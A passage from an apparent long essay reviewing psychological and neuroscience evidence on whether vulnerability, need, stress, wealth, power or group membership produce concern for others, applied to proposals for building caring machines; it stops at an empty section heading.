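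Researchers have partly allowed for this by distinguishing two routes to callousness. In the first, which they think is mainly genetic, children are fearless and rarely anxious. In the second, children who react strongly become callous by learning to shut off feelings that abuse has made unbearable. Todorov and colleagues found that maltreatment was more closely linked to callousness in samples with more anxiety, as one would expect if the second route exists. But they couldn't compare the two groups directly, and they say that only studies that follow children over time and account for genes can show whether maltreatment causes callousness.

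### The Bucharest trial

*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023) describes an experiment in Romanian orphanages that separated the effects of care from those of genes by assigning care at random. In 2001 researchers enrolled 136 children, about 21 months old on average, whose parents had abandoned them at or soon after birth. By drawing identifiers from a hat, they assigned half the children to foster families and half to the usual care, which at first meant staying in the institution. The team had to recruit the foster families because Bucharest had hardly any. The researchers never kept a child in an institution for the sake of the study.

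In *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys*, Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues (2015) assessed 95 of these children when they were nearly 13, along with 50 who had never lived in an institution. The children who had lived in institutions were more callous on average. Among the boys, those randomly assigned to foster care were less callous than those assigned to the usual care.

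This is the best evidence that concern depends on being looked after. The random draw gave both groups roughly the same mix of genes and the same bad start, so neither can explain why the boys turned out differently. Need can't explain it either, at least not in the way Degree requires. Such institutions can keep children fed and sheltered while giving them little attention. The foster children also grew bigger on average, so the children who stayed behind were, if anything, in greater bodily need, but that didn't make them more caring.

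The result is fragile, however. Pasalich and colleagues report that the two groups' average scores didn't differ significantly when boys and girls were taken together. Children in usual care were 7.2 times as likely to score above a cut-off for callousness, but that cut-off was two standard deviations above the average. If scores followed a bell curve, only about one child in 44 would pass it, so the ratio could depend on a handful of children. The adults who rated the children also knew where the children had been living.

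However, the trial probably understates the effect of care. Romania was closing its institutions, and by the age of 18 all but 13 of the children in the usual-care group had moved to families. More than half of the foster children had also left their original foster family. Both changes would make the groups more alike.

As with the Israeli mothers, the caregivers' response to distress seemed to matter more than their warmth. How well they responded to a boy's distress when he was small statistically accounted for the benefit of foster care, and their warmth did not. This part of the evidence is only correlational, because the team assigned families at random but did not assign how responsive caregivers were. Still, the similarity of the results in two such different groups of children is striking.

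Other research on children in care leaves it unclear how much deprivation is harmful, and whether later training can undo the damage. Pasalich and colleagues describe a study of Romanian children adopted in England that found no significant relation between time in an institution and callous traits. They also describe a trial in which a six-week compassion course made no significant difference to how callous adolescents in foster care said they were.

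### Concern as a parent's response to the helpless

The neuroscientists Stephanie Preston and Jean Decety and the philosopher Patricia Churchland have each argued that concern for others grew out of the brain systems that lead adult mammals to care for dependent young. Preston compares the way people rush to help strangers to the way rats fetch pups that have strayed from the nest. She expects the urge to help to be strongest when the victim is helpless and distressed and the observer knows what to do.

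In rats, the response to young can vary widely while the animal's own needs stay the same. A mother rat will press a bar repeatedly to have more pups delivered to her. A female who has never had young usually avoids pups, but living with them for several days can make her start to look after them, even without a pregnancy. Her response to the pups has changed, though she gets cold or hungry as easily as before.

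On this account, concern is a response to another creature's helplessness and needn't start from one's own. That would explain why Danziger's patients could be moved by pain they had never felt. It also fits Marsh's suggestion that a frightened face draws people closer because it looks like a baby's. The account also explains why some animals are vulnerable but show no sign of care. A sea turtle can starve or be eaten, but she buries her eggs on a beach and goes back to the sea. Christov-Moore and his co-authors have to treat solitary animals as a special case, whereas Preston's account would predict little concern in a species that doesn't raise its young.

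Damasio's side can point out that every parent has needs too. Churchland herself thinks that care for offspring evolved as an extension of the systems animals use to look after themselves. If so, the ability to care for others did begin with vulnerability, perhaps hundreds of millions of years ago. But a trait that evolved to meet one need can later work without it. Feathers, for example, may first have kept animals warm, but birds can use them to fly whether or not they are cold. Similarly, a mother's response to a cry may no longer depend on any need of her own, and an engineer might be able to copy that response in a machine that has no needs.

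The account explains less about why neglected children become callous, since they aren't parents. Perhaps the system that makes adults respond to the helpless develops only if they were comforted early in life. That would fit the Bucharest results, but it is a guess. Parental care is also selective. A ewe will feed her own lamb but butt away another ewe's hungry lamb.

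## Stress, hunger and scarcity

Most of the studies of hardship and upbringing measured people's concern for others long after the hardship had ended. But a homeostatic agent's drive is strongest while it is cold, hungry or in danger. If need produces concern, as Degree assumes, people should care most about others while they are in that condition. Yoshida and Man's coupled possessor would instead help less when it is in need, since it feeds itself first when both agents are Low.

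"Need" covers several situations that pull people in different directions. At the bus stop, they would look like this:

- Joint need: both strangers are freezing, and the door of a heated waiting room is stuck so fast that it takes two people to push it open.
- One-sided need: only one of them is freezing.
- Rival need: both are freezing, and there is one blanket, too small for two.

Even if the man had no concern for the woman (w = 0 in the coupling formula), he would help her push the door, because he wants to get warm. Cooperation to meet a shared need is therefore poor evidence of care. But he would keep the blanket unless he gave her need more weight than his own. If only she is cold, his help depends on w, as it did for the students watching Elaine. If only he is cold, Degree predicts that he will be kinder to her than if he were warm. Most experiments on stress and hunger test this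 last prediction, because they put the helper in need but not the person who might receive help.

### Generosity after a stressful speech

Psychologists have long described the response to threat as "fight or flight". Shelley Taylor and her colleagues proposed an alternative, "tend and befriend", in which people under threat protect their children and look for allies. They thought it was mainly a female response, so *The Social Dimension of Stress Reactivity* (von Dawans, Fischbacher and colleagues, 2012) tested whether men show it too.

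Researchers randomly assigned male students in Zurich, in groups of six, to a stressful session or a mild one, and analysed the results of 67 men. The stressful session consisted of 12 minutes of public speaking and 8 minutes of mental arithmetic. In the mild session, the men read aloud together in low voices and did easy counting. After each task, the men played games for real money with strangers who had been through neither session. In the sharing game, for example, a man could keep 30 units or split them evenly, and the stranger could not affect the choice.

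Stressed men trusted the strangers, repaid trust and shared more often, each by about 0.6 standard deviations. They weren't more willing to punish unfair offers or take risks in a lottery, so stress hadn't simply made them reckless. This is the best single result for Degree, because the men were under more strain than the people they gave money to. But the strain came from being judged. A man who has just stumbled through a speech may want somebody to like him, even in an anonymous game, and cold or hunger wouldn't give him that motive. Within the stressed group, generosity correlated with a faster heart rate but not with reported stress or the stress hormone cortisol.

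Other laboratories have not consistently found the same thing. Nitschke, Forbes and Lamm (2022), in *Does stress make us more—or less—prosocial?*, combined 23 studies of 2,197 people who played economic games and found an average difference between stressed people and controls of −0.06 standard deviations, which is practically zero. The type of stressor, the participants' sex and the delay before the game did not explain why the studies disagreed. Veszteg, Yamakawa and colleagues (2021), in *Acute stress does not affect economic behavior in the experimental laboratory*, found no significant effect on altruism, cooperation or nastiness in 192 volunteers. *Associations between burnout symptoms and social behaviour* reported less trust in 70 people after they took the Zurich team's group stress test. In *Social Value Orientation Moderated the Effect of Acute Stress*, by contrast, stressed people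 gave away an average of 37 tokens and controls 29 (p = 0.047).

Small studies would scatter around zero like this if the effect didn't exist, or if it changed direction with the circumstances. *A new study explains why stress makes us both cooperative and defensive* (Setionago, 2026) reports research that supports the second explanation. People under stress may cooperate with potential allies while growing defensive towards whoever caused the stress. The strangers in Zurich had done nothing to the men, so they could count as potential allies. But if stressed people are generous because they want allies, that motive gives them no reason to help someone who could never be useful to them.

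A better reply on behalf of Degree is that nobody in these games is in trouble. *Stress leads to prosocial action in immediate need situations* argues that stress can lead people to help when the need is urgent, and a racing heart is more useful for pulling a child out of a river than for dividing tokens. The little evidence on parents doesn't support this, though it isn't a strong test. *Navigating Stress*, a paper from June 2026, cites two randomised trials in which researchers put mothers under stress just before they spent time with their infants. The mothers were as sensitive as usual. But the infants may not have been upset, and a mother's habits with her own baby are probably harder to disturb than a student's choices in a game.

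### Working for a stranger called Thomas

Giving away money in a game takes no effort, but most everyday help does. In *Acute stress reduces effortful prosocial behaviour*, Forbes, Aydogan and colleagues (2024) therefore had men squeeze a hand grip to earn money. The money went to the man himself on half the trials and to the next participant, whom he knew only as Thomas, on the rest. He could rest for 1 credit or squeeze for 2 to 10 credits, at one of five levels from 30 to 70 per cent of his maximum force. The researchers compared 46 men who did stressful tasks between rounds with 45 who did easy counting.

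They described the value of each offer as

value = reward − K × effort²

where K measures how much effort puts a man off. Each man has one K for himself and another for Thomas. To take some invented numbers, suppose the effort levels run from 1 to 5 and a man's K for Thomas is 0.5. An offer of 4 credits at level 2 is then worth 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 2, which beats resting. If K rises to 1, the same offer is worth nothing to him and he rests.

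At the second-lowest effort level, controls chose to work about as often for Thomas as for themselves, while stressed men chose to work more often for themselves. When the work was harder, both groups favoured themselves. Stressed men who did agree to work squeezed as hard as controls and succeeded nearly every time, so they weren't too tired to help.

This is the reverse of what Degree predicts, but the evidence is weak. The two groups clearly differed in how they treated Thomas at only one of the five levels, and Forbes and colleagues call for larger studies to repeat the test. They also found that men who were already more selfish worked relatively less for Thomas the more stress they reported, while more generous men did not. If that holds up, stress widens existing differences in how much people care about others. However, this finding relies on how stressed the men said they felt, which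 the researchers couldn't assign at random, and the comparison between stressed men and controls showed no such pattern.

### Stress hormones and a stranger's pain

The combined claim depends on sharing another's distress, and stress seems to interfere with that too, at least between strangers. *Bridging the Translational Divide in Pain Research* describes the procedure Martin and colleagues (2015) used in *Reducing Social Stress Elicits Emotional Contagion of Pain*. A student held one hand in painfully cold water for 30 seconds and rated the pain, then did it again beside a second student doing the same.

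Friends reported more pain together than alone, but strangers did not. Strangers also reported more pain together after taking metyrapone, a drug that stops the body from making certain stress hormones, or after playing the video game Rock Band with each other. Among mice in pain, cagemates reacted more strongly in each other's company, but strangers did so only after a drug had blocked the hormones.

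So a system that helps to protect a vulnerable animal also appears to stop it from catching a stranger's pain. This complicates things for Damasio's group, which wants one machine to have both vulnerability and shared feeling. But catching a stranger's pain is different from caring about the stranger, and the experiment didn't test whether anyone helped. By Batson's logic, a student who had caught a stranger's pain might only want to relieve his own distress by taking his hand out of the water.

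The explanation has also become more complicated. *Prelimbic cortex glucocorticoid receptors regulate the stress-mediated inhibition of pain contagion* repeated the metyrapone result in mice, but mice paired with strangers had no more stress hormone in their blood than mice paired with cagemates or tested alone. The groups differed in how active the hormone's receptors were in one part of the prefrontal cortex. Meeting a stranger may therefore change how the brain responds to the hormone without causing the general stress response that the first paper suggested.

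### Before and after lunch

Yoshida and Man simulated the need for food. *Acute hunger does not always undermine prosociality* (Häusser, Stahlecker and colleagues, 2019) reports four studies of hunger's effects on 795 people in Germany. In two laboratory experiments, students ate nothing after 10 pm, and the next day the researchers fed a random half of them before the games, with chocolate pudding in the first experiment and buns, grape juice and glucose in the second. In the largest study, the team approached people outside a cafeteria before or after lunch. Those going in rated their hunger at 7.7 out of 10, and those coming out at 1.8.

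| What people did | Hungry | Fed |
|---|---|---|
| Paid into a shared pot, out of €8 | €4.52 | €3.74 |
| Paid into a shared pot, out of €10 | €5.73 | €6.04 |
| Chose the cooperative option in the stag hunt | 97% | 81% |
| Gave to another person, out of €6 | €2.60 | €2.67 |
| Gave to another person, out of 10 packs of nuts | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Offered to take part in a later study unpaid | 45% | 47% |

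In the stag hunt, each of two players can take €1 for certain or try for €2.50, which they get only if both try. None of the differences in the table was significant once the researchers allowed for the number of tests. When they pooled the tasks in which the other person couldn't respond, hungry people were slightly less generous (d = 0.108, confidence interval 0.001 to 0.216). If we picked one hungry and one fed person at random, the fed person would be more generous about 53 per cent of the time. In tasks where each player's result also depended on the others, hunger made no significant difference.

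The result with the nuts is the most informative. People on their way to lunch gave away half of the nuts they had just received, nearly the same as people who had eaten. Hunger didn't make them kinder, though Degree predicts it would, or noticeably meaner, though most people expect that. The researchers told 197 other people how much of €6 the fed group had given, and these people guessed, on average, that the hungry group had given €1.96.

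Defenders of Degree can object that someone about to eat lunch isn't in much need. The objection is sound, since a student who has skipped breakfast can buy a sandwich, and Häusser and colleagues say they did not study life-threatening hunger. The effects of real famine are harder to establish because no one can run the experiment. Häusser's team cites anthropological work on small societies that share more when food is short, perhaps because getting food there takes several people.

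### Herders on good and poor pasture

Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2014), in *Resource scarcity and antisocial behavior*, studied herders in southern Namibia, who constantly compete for grass for their goats. Their earlier working paper, *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation* (2013), reports that they recruited 120 people, half from an area that yields 400 to 800 kilograms of plant matter per hectare and half from one that yields less than 100. The herders were all Nama and shared a language and religion. The difference in pasture comes from the soil, and newcomers need permission to settle, so spiteful people are unlikely to have gathered on the worse land.

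In one game, two players each received 10 Namibian dollars, and either could pay 1 dollar to destroy 5 of the other's. Destroying money brought no profit and could only put a player ahead, with 9 dollars to the other's 5. Among players on good pasture, 23 per cent paid to destroy money, compared with 40 per cent on poor pasture.

Fear accounts for some of this. A quarter of the players expected their partner to destroy their money, and most of those players destroyed their partner's, although this gave them no protection. But even among players who expected no harm, 22 per cent of those on poor pasture destroyed money, compared with 7 per cent of those on good pasture. The difference between the areas also remained after the researchers took herd size into account, so owning fewer animals doesn't fully explain it.

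The same herders then played a game in which groups of three could gain by cooperating. Each member could put up to 10 dollars into a common project, and every dollar put in returned 50 cents to each of the three. Herders on poor pasture contributed 47 per cent of their money and those on good pasture 45 per cent. Scarcity was associated with more spite but not with less cooperation. Prediger and colleagues suggest that people cooperate when everyone can gain, and become spiteful when nobody can gain and they might fall behind. If so, a person with the same needs will treat a neighbour quite differently depending on whether both can gain by cooperating.

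The result for spite is not very secure. The reported p-value of 0.04 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. The study also compared only two areas, so any other difference between them could explain the result.

Experiments that make a shared stock scarce have had mixed results. Prediger's team cites one in which students took less from a stock when it was scarce, and another in which people who share a watershed in Colombia cooperated less after severe shortages. The team also cites two cases from outside the laboratory. In rural Tanzania, floods and droughts that ruined harvests led to more murders of elderly women, usually by relatives who accused them of witchcraft. According to the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, mutual help among the Ik of Uganda broke down during a severe famine. People in both places were in far greater need than any German student,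 and many of the victims were close to the people who harmed or abandoned them.

### Solidarity after disasters

Floods also bring out some of the best-documented kindness. Zaki (2020), in *Catastrophe Compassion*, notes that most victims of Hurricane Katrina stayed peaceful and many helped one another, and that news reports of New Orleans being overrun by looters and murderers were inaccurate. He finds the same response after earthquakes, wars, terrorist attacks and tsunamis. *Theorizing disaster communitas* traces the evidence back to the explosion of a munitions ship in Halifax, Nova Scotia, when cafes gave away meals, pharmacists medicines, and volunteer firefighters risked their lives to prevent a second explosion. Bartolucci and Magni (2017), in *Survivors’ Solidarity and Attachment in the Immediate Aftermath of the Typhoon Haiyan*, surveyed 288 people affected by the typhoon in the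 Philippines and found that they often helped strangers.

People who face the same danger and can do something about it together often help each other more than they did before. People whose need is theirs alone are on average about as generous as anyone else, and people who compete for something scarce are sometimes less generous. But an agent with no concern for others would also cooperate when the need is shared, since neighbours who dig out a blocked road all get to use it.

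Self-interest doesn't explain everything people do after a disaster. A firefighter who runs towards a burning ship, for example, would be safer running away. Zaki offers two other explanations. One is shared identity. Strangers on a bus that has just been bombed suddenly belong to the same group, and people are generally kinder to members of their own group. The other is that disasters make it easier to talk about suffering, because everyone can see that others are suffering too. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, people who talked more about their feelings in the first week reported more solidarity seven weeks later.

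Neither explanation requires the helper's own need to cause the helping. Zaki points out that people unaffected by the disaster also travel to the scene to volunteer, and send so many donations that researchers have a name for it, "disaster convergence". However, *The Effect of Emotion on Prosocial Tendency* cites studies in which victims of Hurricane Hugo reported more helping than non-victims, and people helped more after China's Wenchuan earthquake if the homes around them were more badly damaged. That looks like Degree, but more people need help where the damage is worse, so residents there could help more without caring more.

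Estimates of how long the solidarity lasts vary considerably. *Social movements and collective behavior*, a 2023 review, says that the compassionate phase usually ends after a few weeks and doesn't occur everywhere. But the increase in helping after the Wenchuan earthquake lasted at least a year. *Heterogenous effects of the Great East Japan earthquake on prosociality* reports that damage from the earthquake made younger people more prosocial and older people less so, though it measured prosociality partly by how many New Year's cards people sent, and these mostly go to family and friends.

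If solidarity fades because people no longer need each other, that would support a version of Degree limited to joint need. If it fades because they stop thinking of themselves as one group, it should last longer where something keeps the group together, such as the lasting associations of survivors that Zaki suggests forming. Comparing towns that formed them with towns that didn't, after everyone had housing again, would help distinguish the two explanations.

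## Power, wealth and concern for others

Solidarity after a disaster may fade because people stop needing each other. Rich and powerful people are usually in that position, since they can buy or command help and face fewer threats. If concern for others depends on a sense of one's own vulnerability, as Degree implies, the rich and powerful should care less than other people do. Around 2010 several psychologists thought they had found this, but larger studies have since contradicted most of their results.

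### Powerful listeners

Van Kleef, Oveis and colleagues (2008), in *Power, Distress, and Compassion*, paired 118 students with strangers of the same sex. Each student first rated statements such as "I can get others to do what I want", which measured their general sense of power. The partners then took turns talking for about five minutes about something that had caused them great suffering, and afterwards rated how they felt.

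The table shows how the listener's response changed as the speaker's distress increased. The last row measures how much the vagus nerve slows the heart, an effect that tends to grow stronger when people calm themselves down.

| Listener's response | Low sense of power | High sense of power |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | β = 0.36 | β = −0.02 (not significant) |
| Compassion | β = 0.31 | β = −0.19 (not significant) |
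| Calming of the heart | β = −0.22 (not significant) | β = 0.37 |

Independent raters found the stories told to the powerful listeners no milder than the others and, if anything, more intense. The powerful listeners' estimates of how upset the speaker was also matched the speaker's own rating about as well as other listeners' estimates did (r = 0.22 against 0.24). But they were less interested in getting to know the speaker, and the differences disappeared when the researchers controlled for this. Van Kleef and his co-authors suggest that powerful people depend less on others and so invest less in them.

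That may be right, but the researchers asked about friendship after the conversation, so a listener could have lost interest in being friends because the story hadn't moved him. They also measured people's sense of power instead of assigning it, so a domineering personality, rather than safety, might explain both why someone gets his way and why he feels little sympathy. Nobody in the study had a chance to help. Most importantly for Degree, the questionnaire measures whether people can get their way, not whether anything can hurt them.

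### Making people feel powerful

Other researchers have tried to make people feel more or less powerful. In *Power changes how the brain responds to others* (2014), Jeremy Hogeveen, Michael Inzlicht and Sukhvinder Obhi randomly assigned people to write about a time they had power over someone, a time someone had power over them, or the previous day. Participants then watched a video of a hand squeezing a rubber ball while the researchers sent magnetic pulses to the part of the brain that controls the hand. When people watch an action, their muscles usually respond more strongly to such a pulse, as if they were about to do the same thing. This effect, called motor resonance, was weaker in the high-power group than in the low-power group.

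The Association for Psychological Science's *Power Can Literally Go to Your Head* presents this as evidence that power impedes empathy. But a person squeezing a ball isn't in distress, and someone could mirror the movement without caring about that person. KMUW's *A Sense of Power Can Do a Number on Your Brain* (2013) also reports that the powerless group wrote essays about a time they depended on others for help, so any difference between the groups could be due to dependence rather than power.

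This kind of research can rest on very little data. A later study from Obhi's laboratory, *Differential Motor Facilitation During Action Observation in Followers and Leaders on Instagram* (Farwaha and Obhi, 2019), compared people who had more Instagram followers than accounts they followed with people who had fewer. After exclusions, the groups had 13 and 14 members. Motor resonance was 1.15 standard deviations lower in the first group. With so few people, a difference smaller than about 0.8 standard deviations would not have reached significance, so any significant effect in a study of this size is either very large or overestimated.

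The essay method has also done badly in replications. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and his colleagues reported that people who had recalled having power were worse at taking another person's perspective. FORRT's replication database entry, *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, lists one replication attempt, by the Many Labs 3 project, which found no evidence of an effect. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, found an overall odds ratio of 0.85 (1 would mean no effect), with a confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.33. The essays may not even make people feel powerful. In the first two of three preregistered studies in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, standard methods of this kind had no significant effect on people's sense of power.

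Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined 106 results from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people whose sense of power researchers had temporarily raised or lowered. They found no significant overall effect on prosocial behaviour. The effect varied with how visible the behaviour was to others and what kind of appeal people received, but they found no sign that it depended on how the feeling of power was induced. Some studies even link power to more prosocial behaviour. Among the 193 people in *Gratitude mediates the effects of power on prosociality* (2025), those who felt more powerful behaved more prosocially, apparently because they felt more grateful.

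### Social class and compassion

The research on social class once looked stronger. In *Having less, giving more* (2010), Paul Piff, Michael Kraus, Dacher Keltner and their colleagues reported four studies in which lower-class people were more generous, charitable, trusting and helpful than upper-class people. Greater compassion and more egalitarian values seemed to explain the difference. In *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior* (2026), Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke cite findings by Kraus's team that lower-class people judge others' emotions more accurately, and by Jennifer Stellar's team that they feel more compassion. The usual explanation was that people with little money face more threats and have to rely on each other, so they learn to pay attention to others.

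In *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries*, Batruch, Sommet and Autin (2025) tested 35 claims from this literature on 33,536 people in the United States, France, Switzerland and India. They registered their methods in advance and let the original researchers comment on them. About half of the claims replicated, mostly those about people's circumstances. Lower-class people generally felt less in control of their lives, except in India, and were more averse to financial risk.

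The claims about concern for others mostly failed. Lower-class people reported more compassion only in the United States, and the difference there was tiny (β = −0.03). When the researchers pooled the four countries and used nine measures of class, including income, education and sense of power, higher-class people reported more compassion on eight of them. Higher-class people were no more willing than lower-class people to lie in an imagined negotiation, and in three of the countries they were less willing.

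The first half of the explanation seems to be true, since lower-class people do feel less secure, but this doesn't appear to make them more compassionate. That is a problem for Degree. A defender could reply that higher-class people also scored higher on self-esteem and, in most countries, narcissism, so they may describe themselves more flatteringly. Batruch and colleagues also did not retest whether lower-class people judge emotions more accurately. To avoid the problem of flattering self-descriptions, researchers have to watch what people do when they think nobody is looking.

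### The misdelivered envelopes

*Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop, 2021) reports an experiment in a Dutch city. A team member dressed as a postman put envelopes through the doors of 180 rich households, with an average wealth of about €2.5 million, and 180 poor ones, with an average of about €27,000. Each envelope was addressed to a man named Joost. Anyone who held it up could see a postcard from his grandfather and either cash or a bank-transfer card that only Joost could use. To return it, people only had to put it in a public mailbox.

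In a separate test, the team promised households €20 if they posted an enclosed envelope within a month.

| What households received | Rich households that posted it | Poor households that posted it |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to Joost with a bank-transfer card | 86% | 48% |
| Letter to Joost with cash | 77% | 28% |
| Envelope to post for a €20 reward | 69% | 60% |

Cash is worth more to a poor family, but that can't explain the difference for the cards, which were useless to anyone but Joost. The poor households were able to post a letter, because most did so when they would be paid. The researchers also posted 85 letters directly to Joost from the same neighbourhoods, and all but one arrived, so dishonest postmen weren't to blame.

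Lack of money seems to explain part of the gap. Poor households became about 8 percentage points less likely to return a letter with each week since payday, while rich households didn't change. This resembles the slight loss of generosity in some studies of hunger and stress. But even after the researchers allowed for the time since payday, rich households were about 31 percentage points more likely to return the cards.

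The experiment is weak evidence that the rich care more. Joost wasn't in distress, and people may return a stranger's letter because they are orderly or think they are supposed to. In one version, sent only to poor households, the grandfather wrote that Joost was struggling to pay his bills. The return rate was 53 per cent, not significantly higher than for the ordinary card. If poor people were especially moved by others' hardship, we might expect a larger difference, though reading a postcard doesn't affect people the way seeing someone's face does.

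### Where the evidence stands

The largest meta-analysis so far also found that the rich are no less helpful than other people. In *Social class and prosociality* (2025), Wu and colleagues combined 471 studies of more than 2.3 million people and found that higher-class people were slightly more prosocial (r = 0.065). If both class and prosociality follow a bell curve, the higher-class of two people picked at random will be the more prosocial about 52 per cent of the time. The correlation was stronger for behaviour (0.079) than for stated intentions (0.039), so it wasn't just a result of richer people overstating how much they would help.

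The correlation between class and generosity was 0.065 when other people could see the behaviour and 0.016 when they couldn't, so some of the extra generosity of higher-class people may be for show. Class makes almost no difference to private behaviour, which is the better guide to concern.

Stark and colleagues think this average combines two opposite effects. They reanalysed 245 of the studies and found a correlation of 0.10 when people had no direct contact with the person who benefited, as in giving to charity, but only 0.03 when they did. So the older idea that poorer people respond more to someone in front of them may still be partly right. But even in face-to-face situations that cost no money, where that idea is most likely to hold, poorer people were not more helpful on average (r = 0.02, not significant).

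The claim that wealth makes people callous therefore no longer has good support. One of the best-known studies behind it, a 2012 paper by Piff and his colleagues that linked high social class to unethical behaviour, had already failed to replicate twice by the time of the envelope experiment. The studies using essays and envelopes don't test the finding about powerful listeners, because they don't reproduce face-to-face distress. But that finding comes from one correlational study of 118 students and needs a large replication before anyone relies on it heavily.

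### Dependence without vulnerability

If powerful people do care less about others, the reason might be that they pay less attention to them or need them less, rather than that they are safer. Wealth also gives people more to share, which could hide a loss of concern. *Individuals of high socioeconomic status are altruistic in sharing money but egoistic* (2022) reports an experiment in which 7,772 people in four countries divided money and time between themselves and someone else. People of higher status gave more money but less time, which suggests that generosity depends partly on what people can spare.

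Of these explanations, inattention has the least support, because van Kleef's powerful listeners judged the speaker's distress as well as the others did. Dependence is harder to dismiss. Stark and colleagues tested it by giving 958 people either $0.50 or $2 to divide with a partner who had nothing. The partner had to accept the split in half the cases and could reject it in the rest. If the partner rejected it, the person dividing the money lost their payment too.

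| Money to divide | Gave when the partner had no veto | Gave when the partner had a veto |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $0.15 (30%) | $0.24 (48%) |
| $2.00 | $0.55 (28%) | $0.80 (40%) |

People with more money gave more of it, though a smaller share. People also gave more when they depended on their partner. Stark and colleagues see this as a model of how working-class people come to feel connected to others, but the players may only have feared that their partner would veto the offer. As an invented example, suppose a partner accepts 55 cents out of $2 six times in ten and 80 cents nine times in ten. Offering 55 cents earns a player 0.6 × $1.45 = $0.87 on average, and offering 80 cents earns 0.9 × $1.20 = $1.08, so even a player who cares nothing for the partner should offer 80 cents.

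Their evidence from outside the laboratory is even weaker. In a German survey, people who felt less in control of their own lives spent slightly more time looking after others, and lower-class people felt less in control. But this link accounted for only about 11 seconds of care per working day for each point on the scale of social class. The causation could also run the other way, since looking after a sick parent could make people feel less in control.

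Dependence and vulnerability often go together, but they don't have to. A woman sailing alone across the Atlantic is extremely vulnerable, but she has nobody to be kind to and nobody whose goodwill she needs. A government minister with bodyguards and excellent doctors is very safe, but he needs votes. If dependence makes people considerate, the minister has more reason to be considerate than the sailor, at least towards voters. None of these studies can separate the two effects, because none varied how easily people could come to harm while keeping constant how much they needed the person they might help.

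### An agent that becomes harder to hurt

This matters for the proposal because a machine that tries to stay intact has a reason to make itself safer, for example by storing spare power or learning to repair itself. If its concern for people came from being vulnerable, that concern would shrink as the machine became safer and more powerful.

The food-sharing game shows that this needn't happen if the concern has another source. An ordinary possessor whose energy is High and whose partner's is Low passes food only if w, the weight it gives the partner's need, is above 0.1, because passing food exposes it to hunger. Much as a wealthy person sacrifices less by giving, a possessor that could never go hungry would lose nothing by passing food, so any w above 0 would be enough.

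But this assumes that w stays the same, as it does in Yoshida and Man's program. If care grows out of relying on partners, as Christov-Moore and his co-authors think, w could fall once the machine no longer needed them. Proponents could answer that designers should keep the machine vulnerable, or that care lasts once it has developed. The second answer has some support in people, since someone who becomes rich at 50 doesn't seem to lose much concern for others.

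That support is limited, because even the richest people in these studies still needed others. A correlation close to zero among them gives no reason to expect a machine that needs nobody either to become callous or to stay kind.

In Stark's experiment, people kept most of their generosity when their partner had no veto. A machine that treated people well only because it depended on them would stop doing so once they could no longer withhold what it wanted.

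## Empathy for one's own group and for outsiders

People get cold, hungry and hurt in much the same ways, whether they are rich or poor or on opposite sides of a war. If sharing these needs were enough to make people care about each other, they should care as much about a stranger in trouble from another group as about one from their own. Psychologists have tested this with groups based on race, nationality, politics and football clubs, and with teams they made up on the spot.

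### Needles in faces and hands

In *Do You Feel My Pain?* (2009), Xu, Zuo and colleagues scanned 33 Chinese and white students as they watched clips of needles pricking people's faces. In both groups, the anterior cingulate cortex responded more strongly to faces of the student's own race. The students may have responded less to the other faces simply because those faces were less familiar.

Alessio Avenanti and his colleagues tested that explanation in *Racial bias reduces empathic sensorimotor resonance with other-race pain* (2010). Black and white participants watched needles enter black, white and violet hands while the researchers applied magnetic pulses to their brains, as in Hogeveen's experiment on power. A hand in pain responds less to such a pulse. The participants' hands also responded less when they saw a needle enter a hand of their own race, as though it had hurt them too. They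 reacted the same way to violet hands but not to hands of the other race. This lack of reaction was stronger in people with more implicit racial bias, measured by how quickly they paired faces with good and bad words.

Nobody is used to violet hands, so unfamiliarity can't explain this result. According to National Geographic's *Racial bias weakens our ability to feel someone else's pain*, Avenanti thinks that people respond to anyone's pain by default and that prejudice later disrupts this response. This is the best defence of Reach among humans because, on this view, having similar bodies does make people respond to each other until they learn prejudice.

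A later study by some of the same researchers suggests that the default is less universal. In *Their pain is not Our pain*, Azevedo, Macaluso and colleagues measured participants' brain activity and pupil size. Both the anterior insula and the pupils responded more to pain in hands of the participant's own race than to pain in other-race or violet hands.

*What factors fuel racial bias in pain perception and treatment?* combined 40 experiments with 6,252 people and found that both Black and white participants saw pain less readily in Black faces. Loyalty to one's own group doesn't explain this bias in Black participants, who may have picked up the same stereotypes as everyone else. Participants who were biased in seeing pain were also biased in the treatment they recommended.

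*Intergroup Empathy* (Čolić, 2023) reviewed the literature and found that studies of neural responses always reported the bias, while only some studies of behaviour did. Researchers usually assume that participants in the behavioural studies hide their prejudice. Čolić doubted this and ran four experiments with 362 football fans, who have little reason to pretend that they like their rivals. The fans showed no bias when they judged pain without context, but they did when the situation directly concerned their identity as fans, such as a foul during a match.

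### Taking half of a rival's shocks

An earlier experiment, reported in *Neural responses to ingroup and outgroup members' suffering predict individual differences*, gave football fans a chance to help. Hein, Silani and colleagues worked with Daniel Batson and Tania Singer on the study, whose design resembles the Elaine experiment. According to Big Think, 16 men from a Zurich fan club met a fellow fan and a supporter of the main rival team, both of whom worked for the researchers. From inside the scanner, each man learned which of the two was about to receive a painful shock. He could take half of it himself, or let the other man receive all of it and either watch him or watch a football video.

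The men offered to help a fellow fan significantly more often than a rival, though the difference wasn't huge. They chose to watch the other man suffer in only nine of 144 decisions. So when they refused to help, they nearly always chose not to watch, as the possessor in the food-sharing game would if it could look away.

Men were more likely to help a fellow fan if their anterior insula responded more strongly to his pain. Refusing to help a rival was associated with activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. This activity might reflect pleasure in the rival's pain, as it might in the prisoners who scored high on psychopathy, but men who enjoyed seeing that pain would presumably have chosen to watch it more often. The study also had only sixteen participants, too few to establish how brain activity relates to helping.

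### Pleasure at an opponent's misfortune

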